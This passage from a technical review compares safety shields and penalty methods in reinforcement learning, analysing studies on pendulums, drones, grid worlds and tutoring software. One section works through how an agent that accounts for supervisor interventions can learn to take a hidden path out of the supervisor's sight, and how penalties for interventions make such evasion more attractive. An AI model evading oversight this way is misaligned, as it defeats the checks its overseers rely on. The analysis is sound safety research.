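In principle, a penalty for corrections need not reduce task performance. The agent can propose the action that the projection would have produced and receive the same reward without a penalty, so the best executed behaviour stays the same. But an agent that explores at random sometimes overshoots the limit and is penalised anyway. Suppose its proposals for a single force vary around its target with a standard deviation of 0.2 newtons, and w is 1. Its average penalty per step is 0.02 if it aims exactly at the limit but only 0.003 if it aims 0.2 newtons inside it, so the penalty pushes such an agent away from the limit.

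This may explain why the penalty had mixed results for A2C, an algorithm that chooses its actions with some randomness. The penalty clearly improved performance on the pendulum and the quadrotor, and slightly improved it on the energy task. It slightly worsened performance on the obstacle task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles.

Krasowski and colleagues also found that penalising each intervention improved training in their benchmark, where the two tasks were again stabilising a pendulum and a quadrotor. In such tasks the target lies well inside the safe region, so an agent that keeps away from the limit is usually doing its job well. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for penalties in balancing tasks, but weaker evidence for them in tasks like the server hall, where the cheapest setting lies on the limit.

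Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies, including experiments with a real quadrotor, in which penalties proportional to the size of the correction often worked better than constant penalties or no penalty.

### If the shield never comes off

A designer could object that none of this matters if the shield stays on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that supports this objection. The theorem concerns a "perfect" filter, which blocks every action that could take the agent out of the largest possible safe set and leaves all other actions unchanged. A blocked action receives the reward of its substitute.

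The first two of the theorem's three parts, on safety during training and on convergence, match what Alshiekh and colleagues proved for their shields. The third is that the best policy for the filtered environment earns as much as the best policy that is always safe, provided it still runs through the same filter.

The third part follows from a comparison in both directions:

1. The filter never changes the actions of a policy that is always safe. The best such policy therefore earns the same with the filter as without it, so the best return with the filter is at least this high.
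2. Any policy that runs through the filter executes only safe actions. An always-safe policy could choose the same actions directly, so the best return with the filter is no higher than the best safe return.

The same argument applies to a shield that blocks only the ledge, if "safe" means "allowed by the shield". The best return the shield allows is 6.57. The agent gets it by proposing the detour, or by proposing the ledge if the shield substitutes the detour.

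Crediting the ledge with its substitute's reward is therefore the right rule only if the shield stays on. In that case, it can even be necessary for the agent to learn to take the detour. Suppose the substitute is standing still, and all estimates start at 10. An agent that updates only the executed action lowers its estimate for standing still, but its estimate for the ledge stays at 10, so it keeps proposing the ledge and standing still, except when it chooses an action at random. An agent that records the substitute's reward for the ledge soon learns that proposing the ledge yields no reward and switches to the detour.

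### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a filter built on the exact largest safe set. A more restrictive filter may block the best safe policy, and one that misses a hazard loses the guarantee. The environment and the filter must also stay the same throughout training, which rules out shields that adapt as they gather data.

"Safe" here means that a violation has zero probability. At the fork, a perfect filter therefore allows only standing still, and the theorem guarantees a return of 0. A designer who accepts some risk needs the version of the argument that compares only policies the shield allows.

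The premise about convergence is probably the weakest for deep reinforcement learning. The theorem covers only the return of the best policy, which most deep algorithms are not guaranteed to find. Action aliasing is one case where this matters. Markgraf and colleagues prove that their two approaches have the same best return, but the approaches produced different results, and penalizing corrections changed those results further. The reward for a blocked action can therefore affect performance even if the shield is never removed.

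Oh and colleagues also tested their method on simulated tasks from a standard safety benchmark. They report that their agents committed no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as agents without a filter. This suggests that the learning difficulties are not always serious in practice.

The last premise is that the same filter is present during use. A shield meant to stay on permanently can still fail because of a broken sensor or a software fault. In Snake, losing the shield reduced wins by 43 for the agent trained without one and by 208 for the agent whose shield gave no feedback. Punishing blocked actions shrank the 208-win drop to 143 at the same limit. If a shield might fail, this is a reason to teach the agent about blocked actions, even if it doesn't need to know about them while the shield works.

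### Training through a learned filter

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies training through a filter to a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints, for which a perfect filter is not feasible. The filter is a neural network that adds a correction to each proposed action. It learns to keep the correction small and to avoid actions from which a second network predicts harm. The task policy learns only from the task reward, with no penalty for corrections. Each update credits the proposed action with the results of the corrected one.

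The argument for training through the filter is that a filter minimises the correction at each moment, which does not necessarily preserve the return. In the fork example, an agent trained without a shield proposes the ledge, and it earns 0 if a shield that substitutes standing still is added afterwards. If the agent instead trains with that shield in place and credits the ledge with the substitute's reward, it learns to propose the detour and earns 6.57.

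In a task where the robot had to walk while avoiding a protected region, FAITH reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the return of an agent without a filter. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not separate the benefit of training through the filter from the quality of the filter.

Zhang and colleagues show that their method would have the guarantee that Oh and colleagues proved if the filter were perfect, but they state that the actual robot does not have it. The filter is only an approximation, and it changes during training, although the researchers hold it fixed during each update of the task policy. At the start, it leaves actions almost unchanged, and the networks must learn from examples of unsafe states. So although FAITH separates the task reward from safety, it does not prevent violations during training as a ready-made shield would.

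### Learning rules that respond to interventions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed how common algorithms behave when a supervisor can change their actions. They found that some algorithms ignore the changes completely, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce their reward.

Suppose a supervisor watches the fork half the time and, when watching, ends the episode with no reward if the agent heads for the ledge. Heading for the ledge is then worth half of 7.74, or 3.87, which is less than the detour's 6.57.

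Q-learning does not account for the supervisor's interventions if it records the executed action. It then learns about the ledge only from trips the supervisor did not stop, so it values the ledge at 7.74 and keeps proposing the ledge. If it records the proposed action instead, it values the ledge at 3.87 and proposes the detour. A method that compares whole policies by their return, such as evolutionary search, also selects the detour.

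An agent that takes interventions into account earns more reward, but it can also learn to evade them. Suppose another path to the ledge is one step longer but out of the supervisor's sight. This path is worth 0.95 × 7.74 = 7.35. The agent that values the direct route at 3.87 now takes the hidden path, because it is worth more than the detour. The agent that ignores the supervisor still values the direct route at 7.74, so it has no reason to hide. Langlois and Everitt argue that developers can choose algorithms that keep agents from learning to circumvent interruptions.

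A penalty for interventions makes evasion more attractive. If the supervisor watched only 3% of the time and there were no penalty, the direct route would be worth 7.51, and the hidden path would not justify its extra step. At the same 3%, a penalty of 10 per intervention lowers the value of the direct route to 7.21, and the hidden path becomes the best choice. A designer who punishes blocked actions should therefore check whether the agent can influence what the shield observes, for example by moving out of a sensor's range.

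## Experiments that compare shields with penalties

Given how the two methods work, a shield should lead to fewer violations, while a well-chosen penalty should reduce performance only slightly and need no safety model. Six studies tested both on the same tasks. Each study introduced its own shield or mask and used penalised agents as baselines, so the researchers had little reason to optimise the penalties.

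### Two early studies

Dalal and colleagues compared their safety layer with a penalty for coming too close to a boundary. In their Ball tasks, the agent sets a ball's velocity to keep it near a target that moves to a new place every two seconds. In the Spaceship tasks, the agent fires a ship's engines to reach a fixed target between two walls or inside a diamond of four walls. It gets a reward of 1,000 on arrival and nothing before. An episode ends if the ball leaves its area or the ship touches a wall.

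The penalised agent received a reward of −1 in Ball or −1,000 in Spaceship for being inside a strip along the boundary. Dalal and colleagues tried six strip widths, with ten training runs for each, and ran a test episode after every training episode. At every width, a significant share of the episodes ended in a violation. The best width differed between tasks and followed no clear pattern. With the safety layer, none of the ten runs on any task had a violation. This excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task used to train the layer, some of which presumably ended in a violation.

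In Ball, the penalised agent earned more reward and had fewer violations than an agent with neither a penalty nor a safety layer, but the agent with the safety layer earned the most. In Spaceship, only the agent with the safety layer learned the task, and the penalised agent's returns were far below zero.

The task reward in Spaceship is never negative, so the negative returns must include the penalties, and they don't show how often the ship reached its target. The penalty may even have encouraged crashes. Suppose the ship has drifted into the strip and needs five steps to steer out, but only two to hit the wall. If the penalty applies at every step, the penalties total nearly 5,000 if the ship steers out, and reaching the target earns back at most 1,000. If it crashes, they total about 2,000, because the episode ends. Dalal and colleagues tried only one penalty size in each domain, so a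 smaller one might have done better.

Alshiekh and colleagues had a robot visit coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in a fixed order without crashing or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. They compared a shielded agent with two unshielded ones, one given an ordinary penalty for violations and the other a large one. The shielded agent and the one with the ordinary penalty reached the maximum score, but the one with the large penalty did not. Only the unshielded agents broke the safety rules.

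This fits the earlier arithmetic on overly large penalties, but the paper doesn't report the penalty's size or the number of runs. The shielded agent also received a penalty for each corrected action, so the experiment compared a penalty alone with a penalty plus a shield.

The same researchers trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart after each crash. Without a shield, the car's reward rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end. With a shield and no penalty for blocked actions, it learned faster and never crashed. In the water tank, agents with and without shields both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without affecting performance.

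### One high penalty against four shields

In a more detailed comparison, Yun and colleagues trained agents on the same two tasks with a low penalty, a high penalty, learned constraints or one of four kinds of shield. They ran training ten times for each method and tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes. The agents had to follow a path designed to leave the safe region, so no agent could follow it perfectly and stay safe.

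In the lane-keeping task, the path swings 2.5 metres to either side of the centre, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. The score is the typical sideways distance from the path (the root-mean-square error), averaged over the middle half of the runs. A vehicle that drove straight down the centre would have an error of about 1.77 metres. One that followed the path exactly up to the limit, and stayed at the limit until the path came back within it, would still have an error of about 0.35 metres.

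With the low penalty, the vehicle's error was 0.53 metres, but it broke the safety limits in 98.2% of episodes, by as much as 8 metres. With the high penalty, it stayed within the limits in all 10,000 episodes, but its error was 1.11 metres. With Yun and colleagues' shield, which uses a trained backup controller, the vehicle also stayed within the limits, and its error was 0.53 metres.

However, the high penalty did better than a shield built on a fixed control barrier function, which also had no violations but had an error of 1.75 metres, hardly better than driving straight ahead. Model predictive shielding, which simulates a return to safety before each action, had an error of 0.68 metres but violations in 2.2% of episodes.

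The drone results were similar. The drone had to fly a loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling. With the high penalty, it rose above the ceiling in about 10 of 10,000 episodes, by 4 millimetres at most, and its position error was 1.14 metres. The error was 0.59 metres with Yun and colleagues' shield, 1.99 with model predictive shielding and 3.71 with the barrier function. The barrier function could correct the drone's thrust but not its rotation, because rotation affects height less directly.

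When Yun and colleagues replaced the shield's trained backup controller with a hand-designed one, the drone's position error was 1.34 metres. The uncertainty range for this error overlapped with the range for the high penalty, though the shielded drone followed the required speed and orientation more closely. Most of the shield's advantage in position over the high penalty therefore depended on a good backup controller.

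Agents with a learned penalty weight had violations in 70.0% of the vehicle's episodes and 41.4% of the drone's, far more than agents with the high fixed penalty. Such methods limit only the average cost, which helps explain the result.

In the vehicle task, all ten networks trained with the high penalty were safe. But if one training run in ten produced an unsafe policy, ten runs would still all be safe 35% of the time. Yun and colleagues also prove that their own shield keeps any network safe, as long as the model is exact.

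But that protection was lost when Yun and colleagues removed the shield from the trained drone policy, and none of the test episodes were safe. The Snake agents also did worse without the shields they had trained with, but the drop was much smaller. Adding the drone's shield only after training made every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41% to 45% higher than when the shield was in place throughout. The drone trained with penalties doesn't rely on a shield, which would matter if a sensor or the shield's software failed.

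### A penalty too small to matter

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compared an unshielded agent with agents whose shields allowed a risk of 0.01 or 0.001, and averaged five runs of each. The unshielded agent, mentioned in the first section, earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava. It gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava, and on a slippery tile it had a fixed 0.1 chance of sliding north or south.

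The shielded agents reached a high reward early in training with only a few violations. The unshielded agent may have learned the best policy for its reward. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.02, because an agent that slips misses the goal reward of 1 and receives a penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of just two steps lowers it by about as much. Crossing would be better than standing still at any risk below 50%.

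In another environment from the same study, the agent had to reach the goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 if the adversary caught it and lost 0.01 at every step. The shield allowed no risk, whatever the adversary did. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and stayed clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the adversary kept catching it.

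This agent had failed to learn how to get past the adversary. Its low reward makes it unlikely that it was accepting a profitable risk. The reward function also gave it little incentive to survive, since evading the adversary for 100 steps loses as much reward as being caught. These penalties failed, but the study tried only one in each environment, and a larger one might have worked.

### A comparison from tutoring software

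In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) ran a similar comparison on software that chooses lessons for students and earns reward for keeping them engaged. Violations include teaching a topic before the student has mastered its prerequisites and keeping the student busy without any learning. MC-CPO combines the two approaches by masking topics with missing prerequisites and enforcing the other limits with learned penalty weights. The researchers compared it with fixed penalties and with a filter added after training.

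The paper's simplest test is a single choice between an engaging but useless activity that earns 1 and a useful lesson that earns 0.6. An unrestricted agent learns to choose the useless activity. When a filter then blocks that activity, the agent's return drops to 0.0005 because it never learned to choose the lesson. MC-CPO earns 0.600. The tables include no result for a fixed penalty here, but the penalty weights in the paper would cut the useless activity's reward to 0.5 or less, below the lesson's 0.6, so a fixed penalty should also have solved this test.

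In a longer test with five lessons, the filtered agent earned 2.94 and MC-CPO earned 3.54. An agent that avoids the useless activity can earn at most 2.94, which is five rewards of 0.6 discounted by 0.99 per step. MC-CPO earned more because it still chose the useless activity 30% of the time, though Olukola and Rahimi present its result as a better return within the rules. MC-CPO did spend fewer steps than the filtered agent on activities that taught nothing.

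In a test with neural networks and a simulated course of 15 topics, the unrestricted, penalised and filtered agents had identical reported results, including a return of 34.64. MC-CPO had a lower return, 32.73, but also lower costs on all three of its limits. Olukola and Rahimi conclude that penalties may not work in such settings because the student learns so little at each step.

This is weak evidence against penalties. By the paper's formula and cost figures, the penalty should have deducted about 27.6 from the return of 34.64. A deduction that large would almost certainly change what an agent learns, so the identical results suggest that the agent was trained without the penalty. One of the two real student datasets raises a similar doubt, because its figures for all three competing agents repeat those from the simulated course.

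### When penalties earn more

Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli compared their recovery-based shield with two constrained methods on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. PPO-Lagrangian learns a penalty weight during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update so that the expected cost should stay within its limit. The most striking result against the shield comes from a version of the cart-and-pole task that rewards the agent for moving at a target speed while keeping the pole upright.

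There, the shielded agent was fully safe at the end of training and had a return of 30.7. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 171.0 and a safety rate of 0.811, and CPO had a return of 152.0 and a safety rate of 0.980. Two other shields used the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances, but their returns were only 43.2 and 65.1. The backup controller, which returns the cart to a fixed equilibrium while the task rewards it for moving, is therefore a more likely cause of the low returns than the learned model behind Goodall and Belardinelli's shield.

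The best choice depends on how bad a violation is. Suppose each unsafe episode costs C, in the same units as the reward. The overall scores are then

PPO-Lagrangian: 171.0 − 0.189C

CPO: 152.0 − 0.020C

Shield: 30.7

PPO-Lagrangian is best if C is below about 112, CPO is best from there up to about 6,000, and the shield is best above that. CPO's safety rate has a standard error of 0.01, so the 6,000 threshold could easily be 4,000 or 12,000. A designer who can accept one unsafe episode in fifty would give up four-fifths of the return by choosing the shield. That loss isn't worth accepting for a simulated pole, but it may be for a machine that works next to people.

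The constrained methods also did well on two simpler tasks. With a single obstacle to avoid, PPO-Lagrangian was fully safe and earned 32.9, slightly more than the shield's 32.2. On the ordinary cart-and-pole task, CPO matched the shield with the maximum return of 200 and no violations.

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO were much less safe on most of the other tasks. PPO-Lagrangian was fully safe on only one of the ten tasks, and CPO on two. In a driving task with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit in every episode and earned a reward of 22.9, while the shielded agent kept to the limit and earned 23.0. Breaking the limit did not increase the reward, so even a small penalty should have favoured the safe policy. The failure on this task was probably due to training or tuning rather than a conflict between speed and safety.

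### What the comparisons leave unequal

The largest inequality in these comparisons is that the shielded agents started with models, extra data or backup controllers, while the penalised agents had to discover the same dangers by trial and error. Yun and colleagues' shield used the exact equations of motion. In the grid worlds, the shields had exact or automatically generated models of the environment, and Dalal and colleagues' safety layer learned from 1,000 extra episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield had a backup controller and a verified safe set from the start, and they call the comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian "not directly fair" for that reason.

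A penalised agent could use this knowledge too if researchers ran the shield's safety check on every action and penalised unsafe actions instead of blocking them. The shielded and penalised agents would then have the same information and differ only in whether the check blocks actions. None of the six studies included such a penalised agent, so their results don't separate the benefit of blocking from the benefit of having a model.

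Tuning also differed between the studies. At the fork, any penalty between about 34 and 990 leads the agent to take the detour. Researchers who tried only 1 and 1,000 would see one agent on the ledge and another standing still, and might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work. Yun and colleagues also left the range between their two penalties untested. With the low penalty, the vehicle had a small error but almost no safety, and with the high one it was fully safe but had twice the error. A penalty in between might have kept the vehicle safe with an error well below 1.11 metres.

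Some studies compared agents that differed in their learning algorithm as well as their safety method. Goodall and Belardinelli's agent trained inside its learned model, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned only from real experience. On the ordinary cart-and-pole task, their agent reached the best performance more than ten times as fast. Much of that speed probably came from training in the model and would remain without the shield. Dalal and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same algorithm for every agent.

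The small simulated tasks help shields because an exact model is available and takes little computation to check. The most complex task with a physical body, the Hopper robot in Goodall and Belardinelli's study, has a state of only 11 numbers. Simulation also helps penalties, because an agent can crash thousands of times without doing real damage. Yun and colleagues' results cover only trained policies, so they leave out the crashes from which the penalised agents presumably learned.

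The studies also provide little evidence of how either method performs when its information is wrong. Olukola and Rahimi added noise to the estimates of what a student has mastered, and MC-CPO's return fell by less than 0.4%. They did not report the same test for the penalised agent.

### A fairer test

A fairer test would give both agents the same learning algorithm, number of training steps and safety model. It would cover perhaps ten penalties, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and as many settings of the shield's risk limit or safety margin, because a single setting gives only one point on each method's curve of return against violations. Plotting both curves would show which method gets a higher return at the same level of safety.

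The researchers would report the task reward without the penalties, because including them makes a penalised agent look worse at its task than it is. They would count violations during and after training, including those in discarded tuning runs and in the data used to build the safety model. They would need more than ten training runs to rule out an occasional unsafe policy. They would test every policy with an error in the safety model, such as brakes that are weaker than the model assumes, and with the shield switched off.

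### The results side by side

The table compares each penalised agent with a shielded one on the same task. Percentages are shares of test episodes after training. Higher results are better except for Yun and colleagues, whose result is an error in metres.

| Study and task | Penalty: violations | Penalty: result | Shield: violations | Shield: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues, Ball | many | better than no penalty | none | highest return |
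| Dalal and colleagues, Spaceship | many | task not learned | none | task learned |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 9 × 9 grid, large penalty | some | below top score | none | top score |
| Yun and colleagues, vehicle, high penalty and trained-backup shield | none | 1.11 | none | 0.53 |
| Yun and colleagues, vehicle, high penalty and barrier-function shield | none | 1.11 | none | 1.75 |
| Yun and colleagues, drone, high penalty and trained-backup shield | 0.1% | 1.14 | none | 0.59 |
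| Yun and colleagues, drone, high penalty and barrier-function shield | 0.1% | 1.14 | none | 3.71 |
| *Easy-to-Use Shielding*, lava | throughout training | reasonable reward | few | high reward |
| *Easy-to-Use Shielding*, adversary | rising throughout training | low reward | rare | high reward |
| Olukola and Rahimi, 15 topics, fixed penalty and MC-CPO | same as with no penalty | 34.64 | lower, not zero | 32.73 |
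| Goodall and Belardinelli, moving cart and pole, PPO-Lagrangian | 18.9% | 171.0 | none | 30.7 |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, single obstacle, PPO-Lagrangian | none | 32.9 | none | 32.2 |
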